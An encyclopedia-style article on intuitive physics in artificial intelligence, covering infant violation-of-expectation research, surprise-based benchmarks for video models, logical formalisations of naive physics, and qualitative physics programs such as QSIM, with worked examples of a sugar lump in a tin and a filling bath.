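# Intuitive physics in artificial intelligence

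## What everyday physical reasoning is and how it is tested

Intuitive physics, or naive physics, is the untaught, everyday understanding of how objects, liquids and materials behave. Suppose a cat is walking towards a cup of coffee near the edge of a table. Anyone watching can tell that a push towards the middle of the table will do no harm, but that a push over the edge will send the cup to the floor, where it will probably break and the coffee will spread. If a piece slides under the sofa, people know it still exists. They make these judgements instantly, without knowing the cup's weight or how slippery the table is, and are mostly right, though adults make systematic mistakes about certain kinds of motion. Since the 1970s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to give machines the same ability, but have disagreed about how to do it.

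School physics is a different skill. In an exercise about the same cup, a pupil would calculate the speed at which an object reaches the floor after falling from a height of 0.75 metres. The pupil applies v = √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and h is the height, and gets about 3.8 metres per second. A pocket calculator can do the same calculation, but whoever wrote the exercise had already picked the cup out of the scene, decided that it would fall, and left out the cat, the handle and the coffee.

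Everyday physics consists largely of those earlier steps, which are much harder to program. Even keeping track of one cup is difficult because, as Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) point out in *IntPhys 2019*, a rigid object's appearance changes with the light, distance, viewpoint and whatever stands in front of it. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, treat the difficulty as a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are trivial for living creatures can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. When they wrote, AI systems often beat people at language, coding or mathematics but still struggled with common-sense physics.

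### What infants expect

Infants have had no schooling, so whatever they know about objects is intuitive physics in a fairly pure form. Many tests of machines are modeled on the methods psychologists devised to study infants.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that babies under about nine months do not search for a toy once someone has covered it with a cloth. He concluded that they lack object permanence, the understanding that an object continues to exist when it is out of view. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, considered another explanation. To get the toy, a baby must lift the cloth and then grasp the toy, and babies of that age are bad at performing two actions in sequence, whatever the purpose. They may therefore fail to search even if they know the toy is still there. The researchers designed a test in which the infant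 only had to look.

Twenty-one infants, about five and a half months old, watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until most of them had lost interest (psychologists call this habituation). The experimenters then stood a yellow box in the screen's path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had gone. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though the full swing was the movement they had already tired of. An infant who had forgotten the box should have preferred the shorter swing, which was new. Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing, and they showed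 no overall preference.

Psychologists use violation-of-expectation experiments, in which the experimenter shows an infant matched possible and impossible events and checks whether the impossible one causes more surprise. "Surprise" here means only that the infant responds differently to the two events.

In *Infants' Physical World*, Baillargeon (2004) used this method to trace some expectations back to two and a half months, the youngest age tested at the time. Infants that young look longer when a toy mouse disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap between them. Baillargeon explains this by the principles of continuity (objects exist continuously in time and space) and solidity (two objects cannot occupy the same space at the same time).

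Infants learn about support, the principle that bears most directly on the cup, more slowly. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) review the sequence in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*. At four and a half months, infants look longer when a hand lets go of a box in midair and the box stays there, but not when the hand keeps hold of it. By about six and a half months, they expect a box to stay up if at least half its base rests on something. At around eight months, they accept less than half, provided the middle of the base has support. They do not allow for a lopsided shape until about thirteen months. Along the way, their expectations are sometimes false, so they are surprised by events that are possible. At seven and a half months, for example, they look longer at a box that balances on a narrow support under the middle third of its base.

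Infants' physical knowledge is also patchy across situations and principles. They expect a tall object to stick up from behind a short screen at about three and a half months, but they don't expect it to stick up from inside a short container until seven and a half months, and they don't notice anything odd about a short cover completely hiding a tall object until about a year. Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992), in *Origins of knowledge*, found that early reasoning about moving objects respects continuity and solidity but not gravity or inertia. The gravity finding seems a little at odds with the example of the box in midair, but perhaps an infant can expect a released box to drop without understanding much else about how gravity affects motion.

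According to the core knowledge hypothesis, infants are born with basic concepts, such as that of a persisting object, or develop them very early. In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024), the hypothesis's main proponent, counts six systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Spelke places them between perception and belief because they work automatically and unconsciously, as vision does, but concern things nobody can see directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched. Part of the evidence comes from newborn babies and newly hatched chicks, which have had almost no time to learn. Researchers still disagree about whether a machine needs anything comparable built in.

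### How much a longer look proves

All of this evidence comes from seconds of looking, and some psychologists think that is too little to support the conclusions. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, revisited the rotating-screen experiment. They habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events (a full swing with no block, a swing that stopped at the block, or a swing that seemed to pass through it) and then tested every infant on all three, plus a short swing with no block. They concluded that preferences for the novel and the familiar determined how long the infants looked, and that object permanence was not needed to explain the results. Paulus (2022) goes further and argues that infant psychology should abandon the method because it depends on too many questionable assumptions.

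The best evidence that infants respond to more than visual novelty comes from pooled data. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants between three and twelve months old, covering expectations about people and other agents as well as objects. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at the unexpected event than at the expected one, and about 1.7 seconds longer at a visually new but unsurprising event than at the one they had grown used to. If visual novelty caused both effects, the same factors should predict both. Instead, age predicted the response to unexpected events, while habituation predicted the response to visual novelty. Visual novelty is therefore unlikely to explain all the results across the literature, though it could still explain some individual experiments.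 The 2.1-second difference may also be an overestimate, because one check for publication bias found signs that weak results were missing, although another found none.

An infant's failure to look longer proves even less. Margoni and colleagues list ordinary reasons for it: the event went by too fast, the infant had too many new things to take in, or the infant could not yet judge depth well enough to see that an obstacle stood in the way.

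### The machine version

A machine has no gaze to time, but many video models make predictions, and a prediction can be wrong by a measurable amount. The model receives the opening frames of a video, predicts what follows, and the experimenter measures the distance between the prediction and what the video contains. Some models predict the pixels themselves; others predict an abstract encoding of them. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the usual formula for a matched pair:

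surprise score = prediction error on the impossible video − prediction error on the possible video

This is the infant researchers' subtraction with error in place of seconds. A positive score counts as correct.

In one example, a ball rolls behind a screen, then comes out on the other side in the possible video but never reappears in the impossible one. With made-up numbers, the model's errors over the four time steps after the ball goes out of sight might be 0.20, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.21 on the possible video (average 0.21) and 0.20, 0.22, 0.34 and 0.32 on the impossible one (average 0.27). The first two errors match because the screen still hides the ball and the videos are identical. The errors differ from the third step, when the ball should reappear. The surprise score is the difference between the averages, 0.27 − 0.21 = 0.06. The model gets this pair right because the score is positive,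 regardless of its size. If the averages were swapped, the score would be −0.06 and the model would get the pair wrong.

If the model's errors are unrelated to which video is impossible, the larger error is equally likely to fall on either video, so the model scores about 50 percent over many pairs. On 200 pairs, someone guessing at random gets 100 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, and gets 110 or more right about one time in eleven. A score of 55 percent on a test of that size is therefore weak evidence that the model does better than chance.

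Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind the whole procedure in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*: if a model's predictions capture real physics, physically plausible videos should yield less surprise than implausible ones. This is reasonable, but a crude model's surprise can depend on something other than physics. A model that always predicts an unchanging picture will predict badly when the ball reappears and well when it stays missing, so it will get the pair wrong for a reason unconnected with object permanence. On the reverse pair, where a ball appears from behind a screen that had nothing behind it, the same model gets the right answer, but this is not evidence that it has learned object permanence.

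### Shortcuts and minimal pairs

A shortcut is a cue in a test item that lets a program find the answer without any physical understanding. For example, if the impossible videos in a test tended to end with an emptier scene, a program could pass by measuring clutter. Test designers usually guard against shortcuts with minimal pairs, which are pairs of test items that differ in one detail that reverses the right answer.

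Riochet and colleagues extended the idea in IntPhys, a benchmark (a shared test on which researchers compare systems) made with a game engine. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a survey, lists it as the earliest benchmark it covers. IntPhys tests object permanence with sets of four films. Each film begins with one or two objects. A screen rises to hide them, then drops to reveal one or two objects. Two films are possible (one object stays one, two stay two) and two are impossible (one becomes two, two become one). The possible pair contains exactly the same frames as the impossible pair, in different combinations. A program can't improve its score by rating films that end with fewer objects as more plausible, because each pair has one film that ends with a single object and one that ends with two.

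A system could still look for violations by comparing the first frame with the last. For this reason, some of the films contain two violations that cancel out. An object vanishes and returns, or appears and then disappears, so the beginning and end agree.

Matching on this scale removes many shortcuts, but nobody can be sure that it removes them all, and 50 percent is the right baseline only if none remain. Garrido and colleagues therefore also tested untrained networks with random weights. On the support videos of GRASP, another benchmark, these networks averaged about 58 percent.

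### Four kinds of test

Judging whether an event is possible is only one way to test a machine's physical reasoning. The system only has to give a number for each video, without using language or handling objects, so researchers can compare very different designs on the same items. Each set of videos tests one concept, so a failure points to that concept. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) extends the format to pairs that a system can solve only by combining picture and sound. However, a system might detect that a cup has passed through a table but be unable to use that information. Riochet and colleagues compare their benchmark to unit testing in software, where an engineer checks each component separately and still does not know whether the whole program runs.

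An experimenter can instead ask a question, such as whether the cup will fall if the cat pushes it from the left. Questions can test understanding of things that are hard to show in a pair of videos, such as causes or what would have happened had the cat stayed away. But the use of language can make a system's score too low or too high. The system may understand the scene but fail to connect it with the words, or it may guess the answer from the wording without understanding the scene, because cups in questions about table edges usually do fall.

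Asking a model to continue a video comes closest to prediction in the ordinary sense, and it needs no human labels because the rest of the recording serves as the answer. But the results are hard to score. A pixel-by-pixel comparison would penalise a model that put the falling cup in exactly the right place but got its colour wrong. Many events also have more than one reasonable outcome. Nobody can predict where each fragment of the cup will land, so a continuation can differ from the recording and still be physically plausible. A human judge can allow for this, but may also overlook a brief physical error, such as coffee running uphill, if the video looks good.

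The most demanding format requires the system to act to reach a goal, such as moving the cup to safety without spilling. Success shows that the system can use what it has learned, which none of the other formats can establish. Failure is harder to interpret because, as in Piaget's cloth test, it may not reflect a misunderstanding of the physics. The system may instead have planned badly or had a clumsy gripper. Success is also ambiguous if the system practised on the same task, since it may have learned a routine that works only for that cup on that table.

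Researchers disagree about where a machine should get its physical knowledge. The oldest view is that people should write down what they know about cups, tables and liquids as explicit rules, from which a program can work out what will or might happen. Advocates of simulation would give the machine an approximate model of the objects in a scene, like the physics engine in a video game, and run it forward. Others expect a network to learn the regularities by training to predict what happens in large amounts of ordinary video. A model trained on text might also learn how objects behave from descriptions alone, because people have written so much about dropped cups and spilt coffee.

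## Writing everyday physics down in logic

Patrick Hayes, a British computer scientist, proposed the most ambitious plan for giving machines everyday physics as explicit rules. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto", written in 1978 and published in 1979, he called on AI researchers to formalise a large part of what ordinary people know about the physical world in a single project. He preferred first-order logic, a notation for statements about things and their relations that uses terms such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had already proposed putting common sense into logic, and Hayes's new idea was to concentrate on physics.

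Hayes thought the plan had to be large because a concept gets its meaning from the facts stated about it. AI programs of the time often reasoned about toy worlds, such as a few blocks on a table. Suppose a program's only rules are that one block can be "on" another and that nobody can move a block while something is on it. The same rules would fit a queue of cars in a narrow lane, where no car can back out while another stands behind it, so they don't tie "on" to resting on something. People also know that the upper object presses on the lower one, falls if someone takes the lower one away, and may slide off if the lower one tilts. A formalisation therefore needs many facts for each concept, and those facts soon involve other concepts, such as weight, effort, friction and shape.

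Hayes wanted a theory that covered the whole range of everyday physical phenomena in reasonable detail and in a single framework. He advised against writing programs until the theory was largely complete. A programmer has to simplify to get a program to run in reasonable time, and may then conclude that the knowledge in it must be right because it runs. Hayes repeated this advice in his revised manifesto of 1985. *Naive Physics* (Blackwell, 2000) explains that the theory was meant to describe the world as most people think of it, so it could include a "force" of sucking that no physicist would accept.

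Another advantage of explicit statements, in a project of any size, is that each one can be used for several kinds of reasoning. Someone who knows that china breaks on hard floors can use that fact to predict what will happen to a falling cup, explain the pieces on the floor, or decide where to put the cup when a cat is nearby.

### Clusters and histories

Hayes divided the work into clusters, groups of concepts that share many axioms (the basic statements from which the rest follow). His examples included support, inside and outside, forces and movements, and liquids. He thought researchers would recognise a good cluster because "assertions suggest themselves faster than one can write them down". He proposed that each member of a committee take a cluster, and that the members meet from time to time to fit the results together.

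Hayes worked out the liquids cluster himself. Liquids are hard to represent because they have no shape of their own, and they merge and divide. He described them in two ways. "The coffee in the cup" can mean whatever liquid the cup holds, so it remains the same thing when someone tops it up. It can also mean a particular quantity of coffee, which was in the pot before it was in the cup and may later be on the floor. The first meaning helps answer how full the cup is, and the second helps answer where a puddle came from. Collins (1987), in *Reasoning About Fluids Via Molecular Collections*, repeats Hayes's conclusion that neither is enough alone.

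Hayes described change using what he called histories. Earlier work in logic had treated time as a series of snapshots, each giving the state of the whole world at an instant. A history is a piece of space-time with limits in both space and time, such as the region an object occupies for as long as it exists. A spill might consist of one history in which coffee stands in the cup, another in which it pours over the rim, and a third in which it spreads across the floor. A kettle boiling next door has a separate history, and as long as that history never meets the coffee's, a reasoner can work out what happens to the coffee without mentioning the kettle.

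The theory follows popular intuition even where the intuition is wrong. It implies that siphons and pipettes are impossible, though it still allows people to mop up a spill.

### A sugar lump in a closed tin

In *Commonsense Reasoning about Containers using Radically Incomplete Information* (2017), Davis, Marcus and Frazier-Logue used histories in a theory of boxes, bottles and bags. One of the theory's simplest conclusions is that an object inside a rigid, closed container stays there.

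Suppose a sugar lump is inside a closed tin at nine o'clock, and the tin is rigid, which here means that the lid stays on too. The question is where the lump will be at ten. Slightly simplified, the main axioms are:

1. Two different objects never overlap. In symbols, for all objects p and q and every time t, if p ≠ q, then not Overlap(Place(t, p), Place(t, q)).
2. Every object moves continuously, without jumping from place to place.
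3. If a rigid object has a closed cavity at one time, it keeps that cavity, which moves along with it.
4. If something in one piece moves continuously, and is inside such a cavity at one time but not at a later time, it must have overlapped the material of the container at some moment in between.

Suppose the lump is outside the tin at ten. The tin has kept its cavity (axiom 3) and the lump has moved continuously (axiom 2), so at some moment the lump overlapped the tin (axiom 4). But the lump and the tin are different objects and can't overlap (axiom 1), so the lump must still be in the tin. Axioms 1 and 2 are the principles of solidity and continuity that Baillargeon uses to explain what very young infants expect.

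The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the tin, the size of the lump, or the route or speed at which they are carried. It would be the same even if someone threw the tin downstairs or the tin held fifty other objects, whereas a simulation would have to compute the collisions. The same reasoning also works backwards in time. If the lump is not in the rigid, closed tin at ten, it was not there at nine. If it was there at nine and is gone by ten, the tin did not stay rigid and closed, perhaps because somebody took off the lid.

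Other containers need more axioms. A cloth bag can come open, so the reasoner has to know that it has stayed closed. Gravity keeps the contents in an open box, and Davis and colleagues add a rule that the contents stay inside if someone carries the box upright. They accept that this rule has exceptions.

Actions make the proofs much longer. It takes 300 steps to prove that, in suitable conditions, someone can put a small object into an open box and that the object will come to rest there with whatever the box already held. Most of those steps show that things nobody touched stayed as they were. People take this for granted, but anyone writing a logical theory has to state when it holds. The theory has 72 axioms and 78 definitions, and it doesn't cover breaking, cutting or gluing.

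### Cracking an egg

In 1997 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University and first author of the container theory, set a problem that does involve breaking. Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page* describes a cook who cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, holds it over the bowl and pulls the two halves of the shell apart. The contents fall gently into the bowl with the yolk unbroken, and the cook is left holding the shell. The task is to write a theory from which all this follows.

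Even a rough list of what the theory must include has about a dozen facts. Eggshell is brittle. A brittle object cracks if something hard hits it with enough force, and the crack starts near the point of impact. Glass is hard enough to do this. A cracked shell can still hold together, but pulling on both sides of the crack widens it. The contents are runny and don't stick to the shell. Once the shell is open, nothing supports them, and unsupported liquid falls. Something that falls from directly above an open, upright bowl lands in it if the bowl is wide enough. A short drop doesn't break a yolk. The cook's fingers keep hold of the shell throughout. These facts also use terms such as "brittle", "crack" and "above", each of which needs its own axioms.

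Davis added variants so that nobody could solve the problem with a few rules made to fit it. In some, the cook hits the egg very slowly, tries to peel it like a hard-boiled one, or uses a coconut instead. In others, the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of loose-leaf paper. Commonsense Reasoning calls for solutions that handle a wide range of variants and include a core that researchers can reuse on other problems. In 1998 Vladimir Lifschitz, Leora Morgenstern and Murray Shanahan each published a separate formalisation, but they still had to find out whether their results would carry over to other problems.

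### Microworlds

Many researchers admired the manifesto, but hardly anyone did what it proposed, and the committee never met. Those who continued to formalise everyday physics mostly worked on microworlds, each covering a small range of phenomena, such as rigid objects that move without overlapping.

Davis compared the two approaches in 1998. He began with three scenarios that he wanted machines to understand eventually. In the first, a gardener ties a delicate plant to a stake to protect it from the wind. In the second, a cook rolls out dough and cuts it into cookies. In the third, someone estimates absolute zero by moving a baby bottle from boiling water to ice water and measuring how much the air inside shrinks. Davis again tested understanding with variants, such as tying the string only to the plant or using a square rolling pin. As far as he knew, nobody could automate any of these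 inferences at the time.

His main difficulty with Hayes's plan was that nobody could tell what belonged in it. Hayes once spent two hours debating whether a picture on the wall of a room is *in* the room. It is also unclear how general the rules should be. Most people would agree that thinner dough makes more cookies. This also follows from broader facts about volume and area, but those facts may belong to school rather than to naive physics. People's beliefs may also contradict one another, and no standard logic can express contradictory beliefs in one theory.

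A microworld avoids most of these arguments because its builder only has to reproduce the conclusions people reach, in whatever terms are convenient. For example, Davis wrote a theory of cutting in which a blade destroys whatever material it passes through. The theory covers slicing, stabbing and filing, and he could use it to prove that a blade starting outside an object cannot carve a sealed hollow inside it.

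Microworlds can conflict when combined. Davis also had a theory of string, which treated a string as a flexible tube with a circular cross-section. A knife halfway through a string leaves a notch in it, so the string no longer counts as string under this theory. He could repair this by assuming that a string parts as soon as the blade touches it, but that is unrealistic. Hayes's plan has an advantage here, because a correct axiom in a single theory stays correct as the theory grows. Davis still thought microworlds were the most promising method available, although he suspected that the goal should be something like Hayes's single theory.

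### Deduction, labour and perception

The best-known attack on the programme came from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who had earlier argued for the logical approach. In 1987 he argued that the programme depended on the false assumption that much everyday reasoning is deduction or close to it. In a deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. But someone who finds a broken cup on the floor and a cat on the table will blame the cat, even though a draught or a careless guest could have done it. McDermott also doubted that researchers could settle what a system should know without deciding how a program would use that knowledge.

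One reply is that Hayes used logic to specify what a program should get right and never asked machines to prove theorems. The definition of a programming language similarly specifies what a compiler should do, but not how. This reply answers complaints about slow theorem provers but not McDermott's main point, since axioms can't justify a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Davis and colleagues make a more modest claim, that deduction is one of several kinds of physical reasoning and is most useful when information is very scarce. The sugar lump example supports their claim, but the cat example is still a problem.

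The container theory itself lends some support to McDermott's second point. Checking its proofs with SPASS, an automatic theorem prover, revealed about half a dozen mistakes in the axioms. Careful people had missed them when writing and rereading the theory. Most were trivial, but one proof needed a new axiom.

The labour is easier to estimate. Davis and colleagues spent about three person-months on some 150 axioms and definitions. They calculate that 200,000 axioms would take 250 person-years if the work grew in proportion, though their figures give about 330. They call this a large but imaginable effort, and point out that biologists have identified about 1.5 million animal species, probably spending a week or more on each. The comparison shows that people can finish very large jobs by hand, but axioms, unlike species, have to be consistent with one another. Nobody knows how much of common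 sense 200,000 axioms would cover.

Perception is a harder problem for the programme. The proof about the tin starts from the statement that the lump is inside it, and the theory can't derive that statement from a camera image. Some physical knowledge is also hard to put into words. People can see that a small bump on the thread of a screw will cause more trouble than a small pit, but few could describe the shape of a screw precisely. Logic can describe shapes with coordinates or even pixels, but somebody or something still has to produce the description. Davis and colleagues accept that machines must ultimately be able to learn from seeing and handling things, since children do, but they think researchers should first work out what there is to learn.

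### What researchers built

The programme produced several detailed theories but very little working software. Davis (2010), in *Pouring Liquids*, proved from axioms that someone can pour a liquid from one container into another, given only a rough description of their shapes and movements. People wrote the container proofs, which the theorem prover SPASS then verified, and the authors describe their system as "complex, highly incomplete, unimplemented, and untested". *Physical Reasoning in an Open World* (Zeng and Davis, 2022) presents a working program written in Prolog, a logic-based programming language. The program draws conclusions about a toy world of containers without assuming that it has been told about every object there.

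Nobody has built the comprehensive theory that Hayes wanted. Bennett and Cohn, in *Automated Commonsense Spatial Reasoning*, call the spatial part alone "still a huge challenge". The manifesto had more influence on qualitative physics, though that field ignored much of its advice. According to Blackwell, nearly all the field's literature cites it, but researchers such as Johan de Kleer, Kenneth Forbus and Benjamin Kuipers mostly wrote programs for restricted problems, often ones they could describe without any spatial detail.

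## Qualitative physics: predicting behaviour from signs and directions

Someone who turns on a bath tap and leaves the plug out can tell what might happen without measuring anything. The water rises, drains faster as it gets deeper, and either settles at some level or overflows. Qualitative physics is a family of AI methods that reach such conclusions from equally little information. In the simplest version, a program represents each quantity only as positive, zero or negative, and as rising, steady or falling. It then works out every course of events that could follow. A numerical simulation, by contrast, needs a number for every quantity and predicts one outcome.

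### A block on a track

The field began with Johan de Kleer's work on textbook mechanics, according to the handbook chapter *Qualitative Reasoning*. His 1975 program NEWTON reasoned about objects on a two-dimensional roller coaster. In one problem, a small block starts at rest at the top of a frictionless track. It slides into a dip, up a curved slope and onto a straight ramp. The program must determine whether the block will reach the end of the ramp.

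NEWTON first applied rules about the local shape of the track, without using the numbers. A block sliding down into a dip reaches the bottom and starts up the other side, where it may carry on or slide back. De Kleer called listing the possibilities in this way envisioning, and the resulting tree of outcomes is an envisionment. This one has five branches. The block can reach the end of the ramp and fall off there, or it can turn back on either the curve or the ramp. In both of the latter cases, it can then rock back and forth in the dip or fall off the track where it started.

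NEWTON used equations only where the tree forked. Let h₁ be the height of the starting point above the bottom of the dip, and h₂ the height at which the ramp begins. If v is the block's speed at the foot of the ramp, then

v² = 2g(h₁ − h₂)

If the ramp begins higher than the block did, v² is negative, so no real speed satisfies the equation and the block never reaches the ramp. For a ramp with horizontal length L and angle θ, a similar calculation shows that the block reaches the end only if h₁ − h₂ ≥ L tan θ. L tan θ is the height the ramp gains, so this means the end of the ramp can't be higher than the start of the track. A block released at 1 metre will reach the end of a ramp that rises from 0.6 to 0.9 metres, but not one that rises from 0.6 to 1.1 metres.

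Some questions need no equation, such as whether the block reaches the bottom of the dip. For the rest, the tree of possible behaviours shows which calculation to do. But the tree also includes impossible behaviours. A block that starts from rest has no speed left if it climbs back to its starting height, so it can't fall off there. The rules about shape and direction don't exclude that fall because they leave out energy. Later programs also predicted impossible behaviours.

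### Signs instead of numbers

De Kleer later worked with John Seely Brown at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in California. Brown and de Kleer (1984), in *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*, set out to keep the useful distinctions of ordinary physics, such as equilibrium, oscillation and feedback, while giving each variable only a few possible values, usually +, 0 and −. Their main tool was the confluence, an equation about signs. The confluence for a valve is

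∂P + ∂A − ∂Q = 0

Here P is the pressure across the valve, A is the area open to the flow, and Q is the flow. The symbol ∂ stands for the direction in which a quantity is changing: + for rising, 0 for steady and − for falling. Rearranged, the confluence gives ∂Q = ∂P + ∂A, so the flow tends to rise if the pressure rises or the valve opens wider. Adding signs works as follows:

| ∂P + ∂A | ∂A = − | ∂A = 0 | ∂A = + |
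|---|---|---|---|
| **∂P = −** | − | − | ? |
| **∂P = 0** | − | 0 | + |
| **∂P = +** | ? | + | + |

Suppose someone opens the valve wider but the flow stays the same. In the column for ∂A = +, the only entry that allows a result of 0 is the question mark, so the pressure must be falling.

The question mark means that the result could have any sign. If the valve opens wider while the pressure falls, the flow may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which change has more effect. With numbers, 3 − 2 is positive and 2 − 3 is negative, but a program that keeps only the signs represents both as "+ plus −". The review *Application oriented qualitative reasoning* treats this ambiguity as the main limitation of sign algebra. Researchers have tried finer scales that also record rough sizes, which determine the sign when one effect is much larger than the other.

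Brown and de Kleer's program, ENVISION, took a description of a device's parts and connections and worked out how the device could behave. It ran on hundreds of examples, including electronic, hydraulic and acoustic devices. When the signs did not determine a single behaviour, it produced several "interpretations", at least one of which had to match the real device. Brown and de Kleer also proposed a stricter test, because a qualitative description fits a whole class of devices. Every device in the class should match an interpretation, and every interpretation should match some device in the class.

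Brown and de Kleer also worried that a model of a part could assume the behaviour it was supposed to explain. For example, a model of a light switch might include the rule that current flows whenever the switch is on. This rule works for most office lights but fails for two switches in series, where current needs both to be on, because it assumes something about the rest of the circuit. Their "no-function-in-structure" principle forbids such rules, so a program has to derive the behaviour of the whole from laws that hold for each part wherever it is used. They conceded that nobody can describe a part without making some assumptions, and asked only that these apply to the whole class of devices.

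### Processes that start and stop

Describing a system by its components works well for electronics, but Kenneth Forbus, then at MIT, found it unnatural for steam plants. Engineers explain a steam plant through processes such as boiling and flowing, which span multiple components. *Qualitative Process Theory* (Forbus, 1984) therefore treats processes as the source of all change.

The definition of a process lists the things involved, the conditions under which it is active, and its effects. Heat flow, for instance, needs a source, a destination and a path that conducts heat between them. It is active as long as the source is hotter than the destination. When a kettle stands on a lit stove, heat flow directly influences two quantities, lowering the heat in the stove and raising the heat in the water at the rate of the flow. It influences the water's temperature indirectly, because temperature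 is a function of heat. All else being equal, temperature rises when heat does, and the theory works without the exact function.

Direct influences on the same quantity add up. In a bath with the tap on and the plug out, one flow raises the amount of water and another lowers it. The signs alone don't determine whether the amount rises or falls, but a program can work this out if it has information on which flow is larger. The program also has to list every active process before adding up their influences, because an overlooked leak could reverse the result.

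Forbus represented the value of a quantity by its place in a quantity space, a partial ordering of the values at which behaviour can change. Suppose a program estimates that a pan of water is between 70 and 80 degrees Fahrenheit. If it widens the range to 70 to 85, its description of what the water is doing stays the same. If it widens the range to 70 to 220, the water might be boiling. The useful comparisons are with the boiling point and the temperature of the stove.

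What happens to the kettle depends on those comparisons. The water starts out cooler than both the stove and its own boiling point, and the heat flow warms it. If the water reaches the stove's temperature first, the flow stops. If it reaches the boiling point first, a new process begins, which turns water into steam. In a sealed container the pressure then builds up, and the container may explode. Without information about whether the stove is hotter than the boiling point, a program has to keep both possibilities open. An earlier scheme of de Kleer's recorded only the direction of change, so it could be used to predict that the water would heat up but not that it would boil.

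### QSIM

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, recalls analysing records of human subjects' reasoning and wanting a representation that would account for what they did and could also derive their conclusions by computer (Kuipers, 1993). This work led to QSIM, which de Jong (2004), in *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems*, calls the most widely used method of qualitative simulation.

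*Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers, 1986) describes each quantity by its direction of change and its position among landmarks, which are important values in a fixed order. If room-temperature water is warming up, its temperature is "between 32°F and 212°F, rising". A landmark doesn't need a number. The water level at the rim of a bath can be labelled "full" and known only to be above zero. The paper's algorithm, QSIM, can also add landmarks during a simulation. For a ball thrown into the air, it derives that the ball must stop rising at some height, and makes that height a new landmark.

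Constraints connect the quantities. Some are ordinary arithmetic, such as "the net flow plus the outflow equals the inflow", and others make one quantity the rate of change of another. The most distinctive constraint, M⁺, makes one quantity a strictly increasing function of another without specifying the function. If outflow = M⁺(amount), a graph of outflow against amount could be a straight line or a curve, as long as it always slopes upwards. Because the function is left open, one set of constraints represents infinitely many differential equations.

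To find what can happen next, QSIM generates possibilities and then filters them:

1. For each quantity, it lists the changes that continuity allows. A quantity can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero, for example. There are never more than four options.
2. For each constraint, it combines the options for the quantities involved and removes combinations that break the constraint.
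3. It compares constraints that share a quantity, and removes any combination that requires a change the neighbouring constraint has ruled out.
4. It assembles what is left into complete states of the system.
5. It removes states that merely repeat the present one, marks any return to an earlier state as a cycle, and starts again from the new states.

### Filling a bath with the plug out

The model of the bath has four quantities, which are the amount of water, the inflow, the outflow and the net flow. The inflow is constant and positive. The outflow is an increasing function of the amount and is zero when the bath is empty. The net flow is the inflow minus the outflow, which equals the rate at which the amount changes. The amount has the landmark values zero and full.

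At the start the bath is empty and nothing flows out, so the net flow is positive and the amount of water begins to rise. The outflow rises with it, and since the inflow is constant, the net flow must fall. A moment later, the amount is rising and is between zero and full, and the net flow is positive but falling.

Continuity allows the amount to stop below full, stop exactly at full, reach full while still rising, or keep rising but stay below full. It allows the net flow to stop above zero, stop exactly at zero, reach zero while still falling, or keep falling but stay above zero. With four options for each quantity, there are 16 combinations.

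Because the net flow is the rate of change of the amount, it must be zero if the amount has stopped and positive if the amount is rising. This removes eight combinations. The outflow removes four more. When the amount is steady, so is the outflow, and therefore so is the net flow, which means it can't be passing through zero on its way down. When the amount is rising, the outflow is rising too, so the net flow must still be falling and can't have levelled off. Four combinations are left:

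| Amount of water | Net flow | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Below full, rising | Positive, falling | No change yet, so QSIM discards it |
| Below full, steady | Zero, steady | The bath settles below the rim |
| Exactly full, steady | Zero, steady | The bath settles exactly at the rim |
| Full, still rising | Positive, falling | The bath overflows |

De Jong works through the same problem with a tank and gets the same three outcomes.

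All three outcomes are possible, depending on the bath. Suppose the tap delivers 12 litres a minute and the drain removes a tenth of the water in the bath each minute. The flows balance when the bath holds 120 litres, so a 150-litre bath settles below the rim, a 100-litre bath overflows, and a 120-litre bath fills exactly to the rim. Strictly, the level in this example approaches its final value without ever reaching it. QSIM allows for this by letting a simulation end at infinite time.

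The simulation also rules out the water rising partway and then sinking again, whatever the shape of the drain, as long as the constraints hold. Once the bath overflows, the constraints no longer describe it, because water is leaving over the rim as well. The modeller can set QSIM to switch to a second set of constraints at that point.

### No real behaviour missed, some false ones added

Kuipers proved that QSIM never misses a real behaviour. If an ordinary differential equation fits the constraints, its solution matches one of the behaviours QSIM predicts. The proof follows the steps of the algorithm. QSIM first lists every change that a smoothly varying quantity can make, then removes only combinations that contradict the constraints. A real solution contradicts none of them, so it is never removed. The guarantee depends on the model, so QSIM's predictions won't account for a leak that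 the modeller left out.

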